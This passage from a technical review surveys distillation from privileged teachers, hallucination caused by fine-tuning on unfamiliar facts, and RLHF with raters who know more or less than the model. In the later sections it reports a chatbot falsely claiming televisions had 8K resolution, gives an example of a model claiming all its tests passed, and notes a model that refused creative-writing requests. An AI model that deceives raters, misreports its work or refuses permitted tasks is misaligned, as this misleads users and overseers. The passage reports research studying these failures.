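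| Student's training | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% |
| Student-Informed Teacher Training | 37% | 74% | 49% |
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| RAIL, with the controller influencing the encoders | 28% | 18% | 71% |

In Corners and TunnelVision, students with an ordinary privileged teacher did far worse than students with no teacher. The main cause was that the students couldn't see everything their teachers saw. When Mammadov and colleagues gave students the same observations as their teachers in these two tasks and a third, every imitation method succeeded 100% of the time.

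A small network was trained to predict the goal corner from the teacher's code at the start of an episode, to check whether RAIL had removed the private evidence. It was right 25.4% of the time, about the same as guessing among the four corners. A similar network perfectly predicted the agent's own position, which both teacher and student can see, from the same code.

RAIL's teacher in Corners therefore has no information about where the goal is, so it has to search the corners, and the student can copy that search. The teacher's only remaining advantage is a simpler description of things the student can also see. That would explain why RAIL did no better than reinforcement learning without a teacher on the two grid tasks, where the student's input is already simple, but beat it by 20 points in CollectHealth, where the student has to interpret images. The driving teacher in *Learning by Cheating*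 probably helped for a similar reason, since its map mostly showed what was already in the camera image.

RAIL needs paired observations of the same moments and a teacher that researchers can train from scratch, which a simulator provides. It also offers no formal guarantee that all the private evidence is gone. ADVISOR works with a fixed teacher, but the student needs its own reward.

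## Language models taught by copies of themselves that have seen the answer

A language model writes a solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token affects what the model writes next, much as a robot's action affects what it sees next. In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher and student start as the same model, except that the teacher's prompt also contains extra evidence, such as a reference solution or an error message.

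### How the method works

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, developed a version for mathematics called OPSD. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The student gets a problem and writes a solution of up to 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher gets the same problem, a reference solution and the student's text. It writes nothing itself. At each position in the student's text, it gives a probability for every possible next token.
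3. The algorithm compares these probabilities with the student's own at the same positions.
4. It adjusts the student's weights to bring the two closer. The teacher keeps the original weights.

Suppose the student is solving a quadratic equation and can either factor it or use the quadratic formula. The student assigns factoring a probability of 20%. The reference solution given to the teacher uses factoring, so the teacher assigns it 90%, and training raises the student's probability of factoring.

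Let x be the problem, r the reference and y<t the student's text before position t. The loss on a solution of n tokens is

(1/n) Σₜ KL( p_T(· | x, r, y<t) ‖ p_S(· | x, y<t) ),

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token, and KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)), summed over the vocabulary. The student input is the problem plus the text so far, and the reference is Z. Because Z reaches the student only through the teacher's probabilities, this is the reversed setting with soft labels. A correct reference doesn't guarantee good labels, since the teacher also has to judge a text that may already have gone wrong.

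Zhao and colleagues found that stylistic words, such as connecting phrases, contributed far more to the loss than mathematical tokens did, so they capped the contribution of each vocabulary item. Hossain and colleagues later showed that when a token's contribution exceeds the cap, the loss no longer pushes the token's raw score up and even lowers it slightly, although its probability can still rise if other scores fall further. For example, if the teacher gives a token 80% and the student gives it 10%, that token contributes 0.8 × ln 8, or about 1.7, far above the usual cap of 0.05.

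### The first results

Zhao and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models and tested them on three mathematics competitions. They compared OPSD with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several solutions to each problem and rewards those with the right final answer.

| Average accuracy | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.1% | 61.2% | 61.8% |
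| Ordinary training on the reference solutions | 35.8% | 58.6% | 59.8% |
| GRPO, best results | 37.7% | 62.7% | 64.0% |
| OPSD after 100 steps | 42.5% | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| OPSD, best results | 43.4% | 63.6% | 64.8% |

OPSD needed one short solution per problem, while GRPO sampled eight solutions of up to 16,000 tokens each. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that fifty training steps with the smallest model took 0.66 GPU-hours with OPSD and 114 with GRPO. OPSD raised that model's accuracy from 34.0% to 38.0%, and GRPO raised it to 37.1%. With the largest model, both methods lowered accuracy, from 64.1% to 60.8% with OPSD and to 63.4% with GRPO.

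The last row of the table overstates OPSD's performance, because it uses the best test score from several points in training. After a fixed 100 steps, the middle-sized model had gained only 0.2 points. Each competition also has only 30 problems. When Hossain and colleagues repeated the experiment, OPSD's average gains were 3.1 points for the smallest model, 2.0 for the middle-sized one and 0.1 for the largest.

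The teacher also had an advantage besides the reference solution. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering. Zhao and colleagues turned it on for the teacher and off for the student during training, then tested the student with it on. Li and colleagues repeated this set-up across the three model sizes, and average accuracy rose from 53.5% to 56.2%. Accuracy still rose to 55.4% without the reference solution, so about 70% of the gain came from the difference in modes. When the teacher and student both used thinking mode, OPSD lowered accuracy to 50.7%.

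Results also depend on the model's earlier training. Li and colleagues applied OPSD to a 4-billion-parameter model that they had just fine-tuned on worked solutions. Its accuracy fell from 34.7% to 2.0%, and the share of its responses with an answer in the required format fell from 89% to 3%. GRPO barely changed the same model.

SDPO, a related method that Hübotter and colleagues introduced within days of OPSD, uses a different kind of evidence. The student writes a program, the system runs it, and the teacher sees the resulting error message or test output. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers*, SDPO solved 48.8% of problems on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench v6, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues also applied SDPO to single hard problems, retraining the model after each failed attempt. This took a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to reach the same chance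 of success.

π-Distill is for learning from commercial AI agents that show their actions but hide their reasoning. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, gave the teacher a record of a stronger agent's successful actions on the same task. They found that ordinary models often can't make good use of such a record at first, so they trained the teacher too. A single network plays both roles and maximizes

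α · J_teacher + (1 − α) · J_student.

J_teacher rewards the teacher for completing the task and penalizes it for actions to which the student assigns low probability, much as student-informed training does for robots. J_student trains the student on the teacher's runs. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two objectives.

On travel planning and simulated customer service, π-Distill outperformed the standard method of imitation followed by reinforcement learning, even when that method had access to the stronger agent's full reasoning. Penaloza and colleagues also tested a version of OPSD that adds a reward for completing the task, and it beat the standard method in some cases.

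### The part of the teacher's signal that the student can't match

The averaging result that Hossain and colleagues proved implies that the best student here matches the teacher's average over the possible references. Without the cap, the remaining loss is the conditional mutual information between the next token and the reference, I(Yₜ; R | X, Y<t).

In the quadratic example, suppose half the possible reference solutions use factoring and half use the formula. The teacher gives factoring a probability of 90% when the reference uses factoring and 10% when it uses the formula, so the best student gives it 50%. The student's remaining loss is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, whichever reference the teacher has.

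In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that this remainder harms training. On each example, the gradient for a token's raw score is the student's probability minus the teacher's. When the student gives factoring 20%, the gradient is −0.7 with a factoring reference and +0.1 with a formula reference. The average is −0.3, so training raises the probability. Once the student reaches 50%, the gradients are −0.4 and +0.4. They average zero, but each example still pushes the student's probability up or down.

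The useful part of the gradient therefore shrinks as the student improves, while the noise stays the same size. Yang and colleagues argue that the noise doesn't necessarily cancel out, because each update changes the model that the next one acts on. Over time, the updates could teach the student to link particular problems with their reference solutions.

Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on questions with images and found what they call leakage: the model sometimes wrote as if it had a reference solution when answering, though it had none. In one response, it wrote that "the reference solution says" no, which contradicted its own calculation, and began rechecking its work. Such mentions became steadily more common over 100 training steps. Accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell.

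If a fresh reference were drawn at random each time, the part of the signal that the student can't match would act like the unlearnable error in earlier sections, slowing the student down without leading it to a wrong answer. But each training problem usually comes with one fixed reference. Hossain and colleagues point out that a sufficiently capable student could in principle infer something about the reference from the problem alone. If the student sees a problem many times, it can also lower its loss by memorizing which method that problem's reference used.

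However, memorization is probably not the main cause of the leakage that Yang and colleagues observed. They used 256 questions per step, so 100 steps covered 25,600 questions, about a fifth of their training set, and most questions probably came up no more than once. A simpler explanation is that a teacher with a reference in its prompt tends to mention one, whatever the reference contains. This habit survives averaging over references, which makes it learnable error. *Look Before You LEAP* makes the same point about images: only behaviour that depends on the hidden evidence averages out, so the rest passes to the student intact.

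A membership-inference test, which checks whether a model behaves differently on its training examples than on similar new ones, could separate these explanations. If the student gave unusually high probabilities to the reference solutions for its training problems, it would have memorized links between problems and references. If it mentioned an imaginary reference equally often on training problems and new ones, it would only have picked up a habit.

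To prevent leakage, Yang and colleagues stopped using the teacher's probabilities as a target. In their method, RLSD, the correctness of the final answer determines whether training encourages or discourages the tokens in a solution. The teacher adjusts only the strength of this effect, by at most 10% for any token, and its influence falls to zero over the first 50 steps. RLSD raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 51.5% to 56.2%, compared with 53.9% for GRPO and 52.5% for OPSD. The lead over GRPO is large for such a small adjustment, so the experiment would be worth repeating.

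### What the teacher does with the right solution

Hossain and colleagues measured how much the reference solution helps the teacher. They cut off the student's failed attempts at various points and let the original model continue from there with different references in its prompt. The table shows how often the model reached the right answer.

| Reference | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
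|---|---|---|
| The right solution | 77% | 67% |
| The final answer only | 61% | 59% |
| The right solution with the answer removed | 59% | 57% |
| An empty reference | 37% | 41% |
| A solution to an unrelated problem | 32% | 37% |
| No reference section in the prompt | 37% | 50% |

The content of the right solution matters here, because empty and unrelated references gave no benefit. But some solutions still revealed the answer after the researchers removed it from the end. When those cases were excluded, the smaller model reached the right answer 51% of the time with a solution whose answer had been removed, and the larger model 50%. The larger model therefore gained almost nothing from the reasoning alone.

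Seeing the solution helped the teacher much less when the student's attempt was already succeeding. If the original attempt had ended correctly, the smaller model reached the right answer 99% of the time with the solution and 95% without it. In OPSD training, only 28% of that model's attempts ended correctly, and 62% hit the length limit before giving an answer. So most of the training was on attempts where the teacher relied most on evidence the student didn't have.

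Hossain and colleagues' alternative, OASIS, samples eight attempts at each problem and trains the student only on the shortest correct one. As a reference, the teacher sees another attempt at the same problem, usually a failed one. OASIS raised accuracy by 3.6, 3.8 and 3.2 points for the three model sizes, so its benefit didn't shrink for the largest model as much as OPSD's did. Avoiding hidden evidence may not be the whole reason, because OASIS also trains on shorter, finished solutions. For the smallest model, OASIS generated about 16 times as many tokens as OPSD.

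According to *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Armandpour and colleagues reached a different conclusion about where distillation helps. They estimated whether raising or lowering each token's probability would improve the student's chance of success, and compared this with the teacher's signal. The signal helped mainly on wrong attempts and was mostly noise on correct ones. They measured individual updates, while Hossain and colleagues compared accuracy after training. A teacher could give a useful signal on a failed attempt and still, over many updates, teach habits that work only with the solution in view.

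### Solutions to other problems

In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) tested three Qwen3 models, giving the teacher a different problem with its worked solution and telling it that this was not a hint for the current problem. Averaged over three competitions, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 20.4% to 31.1% when the teacher saw the right solutions and to 41.4% when it saw solutions to other problems. If students learned mainly from the hidden solution, solutions to other problems should have been much less useful.

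They ran more controls on the 4-billion-parameter model, with thinking mode off for both teacher and student:

| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Student's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| (Before training) | 18.7% |
| The right solution | 23.1% |
| Solutions to various other mathematics problems | 26.1% |
| The same algebra solution every time | 28.5% |
| That algebra solution with an error in it | 29.6% |
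| The correct final answer only | 15.3% |
| Solutions to physics problems | 15.9% |
| A solution to 1 + 1 | 4.3% |
| Nothing | 0.8% |

An incorrect solution to an irrelevant problem did better than the right solution, so the student's gains can't depend on learning the answer. The training is also fragile. If the teacher had the same prompt as the student, it would have nothing to teach, and accuracy should stay at 18.7%. At the bottom of the table, accuracy fell to 0.8%, probably because even small differences in the instructions can make the student worse. Students wrote about 19,000 tokens per response with the 1 + 1 example, compared with about 6,400 with the algebra solution. A good example may help partly by showing what a finished solution looks like.

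These figures come from one training run per condition. With thinking mode on, the 8-billion-parameter model scores about 62% on the same competitions, so it could get from 20% to 41% by using skills it already has.

Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison on five models, with teacher and student always in the same mode. The models averaged 49.6% accuracy before training.

| Teacher's reference | Training attempts of up to 256 tokens | Up to 1,024 tokens |
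|---|---|---|
| The right solution | 50.5% | 48.6% |
| A solution to an unrelated problem | 48.9% | 48.5% |
| The final answer only | 45.9% | 44.6% |

With short attempts, the right solution worked slightly better than an unrelated one. With longer attempts, the two worked almost equally well, but both left the models slightly worse than before. Li and colleagues also replaced correct final answers with wrong ones. The smallest Qwen3 model improved from 34.0% to 39.9% with correct answers, and to 40.8% or 42.2% with wrong answers, depending on how the researchers chose them. OLMo-3-7B-Think, a model from another family, fell from 63.5% to between 56.9% and 58.9%, whether the answers were correct or wrong.

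These results are compatible with the recovery test, in which only the right solution helped, because that test measured what the teacher can do with a reference in its prompt, and a student has to work without one. The student can learn whatever the teacher does in response to worked solutions in general, such as setting out steps and finishing with an answer, but it can learn the content of a particular solution only if it can work that content out from the problem. An ideal student always could, because the problem determines the answer, but for a real student that can't solve the problem, the content is close to noise.

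### Answers, hints and corrections

The final answer alone was a poor reference in most of these experiments, and Yu and colleagues found the same in *DOPD*. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers*, they compared five kinds of evidence on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. The student scored 63.0 when its teacher saw no extra evidence, 59.5 when the teacher saw only the final answer, and 71.3 when the teacher saw step-by-step hints that left out the calculations. The teacher was a stronger model than the student, so part of what it taught may have been its own ability to turn hints into good reasoning. A copy of the student might not do this as well.

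Kara and Ersoy, in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, used a copy of the student as the teacher and showed it a corrected version of the student's attempt. A separate model made the corrections, keeping the right steps word for word and rewriting only the wrong ones in the student's style. According to the review, students trained this way scored 5.3 points higher than students whose teachers saw reference solutions. A correction changes the teacher's probabilities mainly where the student went wrong, whereas a reference solution changes them nearly everywhere because its wording and method differ from the student's. Unlike plain self-distillation, this method needs a capable critic.

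The best kind of evidence may also depend on the student. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared full solutions with four shorter references: the name of a strategy, a description of the problem that suggests no method, the problem's category, and the final answer. The best choice varied with the task and the model's size. The initial distance between the teacher's and student's probabilities didn't predict which would work best.

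Another option is to reveal part of the solution and limit the influence of the rest. In a method called AR-OPD, one teacher sees the first half of a worked solution and another sees all of it. The student's target is

half-solution teacher + 0.6 × (full-solution teacher − half-solution teacher).

If the first gives a token a probability of 30% and the second 80%, the target is 60%. *One Symptom, Three Levers* reports that this reduced shortcuts in students' solutions by more than 20%.

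### Fewer signs of doubt

A model that doesn't have the answer often writes words such as "wait" or "maybe" before it checks a step or tries another method. A teacher with the solution in its prompt has less use for these words and gives them lower probabilities. Shen and colleagues describe the signal at each token as pointwise mutual information, which measures how much the reference raises or lowers that token's probability:

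log p_T(v | x, r, y<t) − log p_S(v | x, y<t).

If the student gives "wait" a probability of 10% and the teacher gives it 2%, the value is −1.6, and training makes the word rarer. Averaging over references doesn't help, because seeing almost any correct solution makes the teacher less likely to write "wait". The student therefore learns to express less doubt, even though it needs to check its work as much as before.

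A teacher's usual way of writing can outweigh the effect of the solution it has seen. In Li and colleagues' data, 31.6% of a Qwen3 model's responses contained the word "wait" when thinking mode was off. After the model learned from a copy of itself that saw full solutions, also with thinking mode off, that share fell to 18.2%, and the share with signs of self-correction fell from 35.7% to 21.0%. When the teacher used thinking mode, both shares rose instead, to 47.0% and 49.9%.

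The harm is greatest in models that depend on long reasoning. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur and colleagues tested five such models and found relative accuracy losses of up to 17%, according to *One Symptom, Three Levers*. A 17% loss would take a model from 60% to about 50%. Full solutions gave the best results when the models had to answer briefly, but the effect reversed when they had room for long reasoning. Kaur and colleagues also found fewer points at which the models' reasoning could change direction. The same kind of evidence helped models trained to follow instructions without long reasoning.

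A similar loss of variety can go unnoticed when the average score rises. The review also describes a study by Nicolicioiu and colleagues, who used the student's own successful attempts as references. The student's success rate on a single attempt rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. Successful attempts mostly use the model's most common method, so the teacher keeps reinforcing it, and rarer methods that also work become less likely.

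### A teacher that sees a close-up

In *Look Before You LEAP*, published in November 2026, the student answers questions about a full photograph, while the teacher gets an enlarged crop of the relevant part, such as a distant sign. That part typically makes up 68% of the teacher's visual input but only 1.1% of the student's. With the crop, the original model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions rises from 50.6% to 77.2%.

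The researchers tested their own method, LEAP, alongside four students that other teams had trained this way. All started from the same 4-billion-parameter model, which can call a tool to zoom in.

| Model | Accuracy on six benchmarks | Answered "yes" to false claims | Used the zoom tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.5% | 35.1% | 100% |
| Vision-OPD | 76.8% | 52.5% | 50% |
| VAD | 79.1% | 61.0% | 59% |
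| OPD-Aha | 80.5% | 49.2% | 23% |
| OPD-V | 77.4% | 62.8% | 7% |
| LEAP | 82.2% | 45.3% | 87% |

All four earlier students became more accurate, so they learned to read the full image better. But they also agreed with more false claims and zoomed in less. A teacher that already has the crop can answer confidently without searching the image. It is confident whatever the crop shows, so the student can fully copy that confidence. The details in the crop vary from image to image, and the student can copy the right answer only when it can make out those details in the full image.

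In this case the student can get the missing evidence itself, because the teacher's crop is part of the image the student already has. LEAP therefore trains the student separately on what to answer, where to zoom and when to zoom. The student learns what to answer from the teacher, and where to zoom from a reward for choosing a region that overlaps the teacher's crop. It also becomes more likely to zoom on the kinds of question it gets wrong without zooming. On ZoomBench, a benchmark of small details, the student scored 69.6% with the regions it chose and 69.5% with the correct regions supplied by the researchers.

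The original model's score also rises to 75.4% when it follows LEAP's zooming procedure, so zooming accounts for some of LEAP's lead in the table. The same procedure helps Vision-OPD much less on ZoomBench, closing only 14% of the gap between answering from the full image and answering with the correct close-up. LEAP didn't completely remove the overconfidence, and still agreed with false claims 10 points more often than the original model.

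## Human labelers who know what the model does not: written answers and ratings

People also train language models, and they often know things the model doesn't. In supervised fine-tuning, they write answers and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own answers, people score or compare them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Either way, the person's extra evidence reaches the model only through an answer or a score. A model trained on written answers has to reproduce answers that depend on this evidence, while a model trained on ratings only has to find answers that score well.

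### How correct answers can teach guessing

In an April 2023 lecture, recorded in Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*, the OpenAI co-founder discussed why language models make things up. According to The Decoder, he described a pretrained model as containing a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers off the graph.

Suppose the fine-tuning data include a question about the genre of *Star Wars*, and the writer answers "sci-fi". The model already has this fact, so it learns to report what it has. The data also include a question about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the writer answers "Solo". If the model doesn't have this fact, it learns to name a film anyway. Both answers are correct, and the writer can't tell the two cases apart without knowing which facts the model has.

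Goldberg (2023), a computer scientist unrelated to the earlier study of clinicians, explained the argument. Memorizing the answer about Han Solo does little harm by itself, but fine-tuning is meant to teach habits that carry over to new questions, and here the habit is making up an answer. Similarly, a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers learns to make up facts when those answers contain facts it lacks. It may also learn to decline questions that it could have answered but ChatGPT couldn't.

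Leo Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021), an earlier version of the argument, applies the averaging result to a writer who has information the model lacks. A perfect imitator in effect picks one possibility for what the writer knows, with the probability it assigns to that possibility, and then writes as confidently as someone who had observed it. If the model has no information about a person's birthday, it gives each date a probability of 1/365, writes one date in the writer's confident style, and is wrong 99.7% of the time.

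The model's probabilities are as accurate as they can be given its input, but the reader sees only one sample from them. This can happen even if every training label is correct.

### New facts and old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts affects a model. They used Google's PaLM 2-S and simple questions about people, places and works. To find out which questions the model could already answer, they asked each one with ten different sets of examples in the prompt, each time taking the most likely answer and 16 random samples. They called a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer, and highly known if its most likely answer was always right.

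They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets containing different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and including them did almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its answers to other questions were worse.

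The damage grew roughly linearly with the share of the training data that consisted of unknown facts the model had fitted. In a regression across all the training sets, accuracy fell by 8.3 points times that share, and rose by 7.3 points times the share that consisted of known facts the model had fitted. For a set that is half unknown, this implies a loss of about 4 points from learning the unknown half, close to the measured drop from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8% after 50 passes.

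Training on one kind of fact at a time shows how much the model can lose. These are accuracies on highly known facts that were not in the training data:

| Facts used for fine-tuning | Early stop | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes answered correctly | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Correct only in random samples | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model trained on the half-unknown set then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Over all the test questions, it got 36% right and 22% wrong and declined 41%, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong before the change. Its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at 61.8% with longer training. But this method requires checking what the model knows, which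 took 170 model runs per question.

### Wrong answers copy the unfamiliar examples

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model reduces its training loss on unfamiliar questions by learning one "blind guess" for all of them, and that it gives that guess when a new question is unfamiliar.

In one experiment, two copies of Llama 2 7B were trained on multiple-choice questions. In the first model's training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second's, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. Both models usually chose correctly on familiar questions. As questions became less familiar, the first model's choices approached an even spread over all four letters, and the second's approached an even split between B and C.

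In a test with trivia questions, researchers labeled the ones unfamiliar to the model "I don't know", and the model learned to say this more often as questions became less familiar. When they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on questions chosen at random, the model used the phrase equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. The number of refusals in the data therefore matters less than which questions have them as labels.

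In these results, the model learns the kind of response that people give to a type of question, because that kind of response is easy to predict from the question. The particular fact in a written answer is hard to predict, so little of it carries over to new questions.

### What later work changed

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, questioned whether a habit of guessing explains why models lose facts they had. They taught a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, up to a million invented facts of the form "this place is in that country". Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If models lost facts because they were trained to assert things they didn't know, both kinds of name should have caused similar losses.

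With a million facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the identifiers lowered it by at most 4. With 10,000 facts, the researchers also tried names with one or two pieces replaced by identifier fragments. Accuracy fell by 10.3 points with the realistic names, 7.2 and 3.8 with the mixtures, and 2.1 with the identifiers. The more similar the names were to real cities inside the model before training, the more accuracy fell.

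Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the main cause is interference. The model stores similar names in similar ways, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes it more likely to place Milan in Greece. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related finding by Sun and colleagues, that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

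Interference is also easier to prevent than bad behavior that the labels reinforce. Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for departing from the predictions of an earlier copy, which had no extra evidence. On a mixture of real known and unknown facts, this reduced the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new ones.

This weakens Gekhman and colleagues' results as evidence for Schulman's argument, but it doesn't refute the argument. Kaplan and colleagues measured errors only on facts the model had known well, whereas Schulman was mainly concerned with questions the model can't answer. A model could also learn to guess about strange identifiers and still answer questions about Milan normally, which would fit Kang and colleagues' findings.

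Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested the argument on longer answers. They split the answers in a set of human-written conversations into single claims, asked the untrained model five questions about each claim, and removed the claims it couldn't reliably recall. If too little was left, they replaced the answer with a refusal. After training on the original answers, Qwen3 4B wrote biographies in which the person's Wikipedia article supported 36% of the claims. Training on the rewritten answers raised this to 56%, but the model refused 252 of the 500 requests instead of 4 and stated about half as many supported facts in total.

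They then varied only the share of known claims, keeping the questions and the number of refusals in the training data the same:

| Known share of factual claims in training | Biographies refused, out of 500 | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The training data for all three models included 302 refusals, but only the first model learned to refuse often. Kang and colleagues' account suggests that this is because the answers in the first set never state anything the model doesn't know, so lacking the facts reliably goes with refusing. The other sets also contain confident answers full of unfamiliar claims. The jump between 50% and 100% suggests that removing only some of these claims may do little good. The model trained on the rewritten answers also refused too broadly. In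 a test of following instructions, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, most of them for creative writing.

Unfamiliar training answers don't explain every invented fact. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two similar scientists matched a description, when only one detail distinguished them. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight set-ups, and many errors came from models that answered correctly when asked about that detail by itself. Because those models failed to use knowledge they had, matching the training answers to what a model knows wouldn't necessarily prevent these errors.

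### Why ratings can teach "I don't know"

Let a be an answer, X the question and Z what the person knows. S(a, X, Z) is the score that a rater who knows Z gives to answer a. With enough data, the two kinds of training lead to

imitation: P_model(a | X) = E[ P_writer(a | X, Z) | X ]

ratings: the model gives the answer a with the highest E[ S(a, X, Z) | X ].

The first line averages what the writer would do, and the second averages how good the model's own answer is. A writer who always knows the answer never writes "I don't know", so a model that imitates the writer perfectly never does either. A model trained on ratings can learn that "I don't know" scores best when it can't tell which answer is right. Training on reward had the same advantage over imitation in the four-door task, where the student needed a safe door that its teacher never opened.

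Suppose that, for the question about the Han Solo film, the model assigns probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% to three titles. A correct title scores 2 and a wrong one scores −3. The table shows each response's average score, depending on the score for declining to answer.

| Response | How often an imitator gives it | Average score if "I don't know" scores 0 | If "I don't know" scores −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
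| First title | 40% | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Second title | 35% | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| Third title | 25% | −1.75 | −1.75 |
| "I don't know" | 0% | 0 | −3 |

Under the first scoring rule, the model should decline to answer unless it is more than 60% sure, while under the second it should always guess. Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with these two rules. As questions became less familiar, the model trained with the first rule said more often that it didn't know, and the one trained with the second guessed more often.

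Ratings teach a model to admit ignorance only if doing so scores better than guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, declining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. They suggest deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points.

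Ratings can't reward a model for saying "I don't know" if it never says it, so Goldberg suggests first training it on some written examples and then using ratings to teach it when to use the phrase. Raters who choose the better of two answers also don't report how much better it is. According to The Decoder, Schulman thought this meant models lacked the information they need to learn exactly when to decline to answer.

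### Scores given after the consequences

A rater can't judge some answers until their consequences are known. In *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the rater sees a simulated outcome before scoring the answer.

In the main experiment, a shopping chatbot saw a table of three products, with the price and eight features of each. The customer, played by a large language model, couldn't see the features and had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. In ordinary training, the customer talked to the chatbot, decided what to buy and rated the service immediately. In RLHS, the customer found out whether the chosen product met the requirement before rating the service. Each rating compared the service of two chatbots, and Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training in each setting.

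They also scored how well the customer's choice turned out. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. With immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose during training while this score fell below zero. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With hindsight ratings, both satisfaction and the score improved.

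Liang and colleagues then tested two finished chatbots with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants asked about the products and received responses that one of the chatbots had written in advance. They decided whether to buy, rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product.

| | Immediate ratings in training | Hindsight ratings in training |
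|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual outcome, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots equally at first, so immediate ratings would not have shown the difference between them. The chatbot trained with hindsight also did better on other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up content, it scored 0.50 on average, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the one trained with immediate ratings.

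The study is good evidence that raters should see outcomes, though people only tested the finished chatbots and gave none of the training ratings. It is weaker evidence about raters who know more than the model, because the outcome mostly showed the rater what the chatbot could already see, such as whether a television had 8K resolution. The outcome could reveal something new to both only where the table left a feature unspecified.

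### Raters who see less than the model

The ordinary training in this experiment has the opposite problem. When the chatbot has evidence that the rater lacks, it can raise its score by changing what the rater believes.

Suppose a model writes a program and runs ten tests, two of which fail. The rater reads only the model's report. An honest report scores 6 out of 10. A report that every test passed scores 9, or 0 if the rater discovers that it is false. The false report scores higher on average if the rater catches it less than a third of the time. Liang and colleagues cite a theoretical paper from 2024, *When Your AI Deceives You*, which found that RLHF could teach deception when the people giving feedback can't fully observe an assistant's actions. Given this theory, we would expect claims like the one their chatbot made about the televisions.

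Written answers cause a different problem when the writer knows less than the model. In Gao's example, the model gathers information it doesn't need and then ignores it, so its decision is as poor as the person's. This wastes some of the model's ability and may hide it, but imitation gives the model no incentive to mislead the writer. Imitation is therefore riskier than ratings when the person knows more than the model, but ratings can be riskier in the opposite case.

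According to The Decoder's report on Schulman's lecture, raters sometimes lack the information to check a claim, and RLHF then rewards what sounds right. Giving raters more evidence reduces the problem, but they can misread it.

### Do a rater's mistakes average out?

Write the score as the answer's true value plus the rater's error. With enough ratings, an answer's average score is

E[true value of a | X] + b(a, X),

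where b(a, X) is the average error for that answer to that question. Errors that vary with the rater's evidence and balance out for every answer disappear, as they do in imitation.

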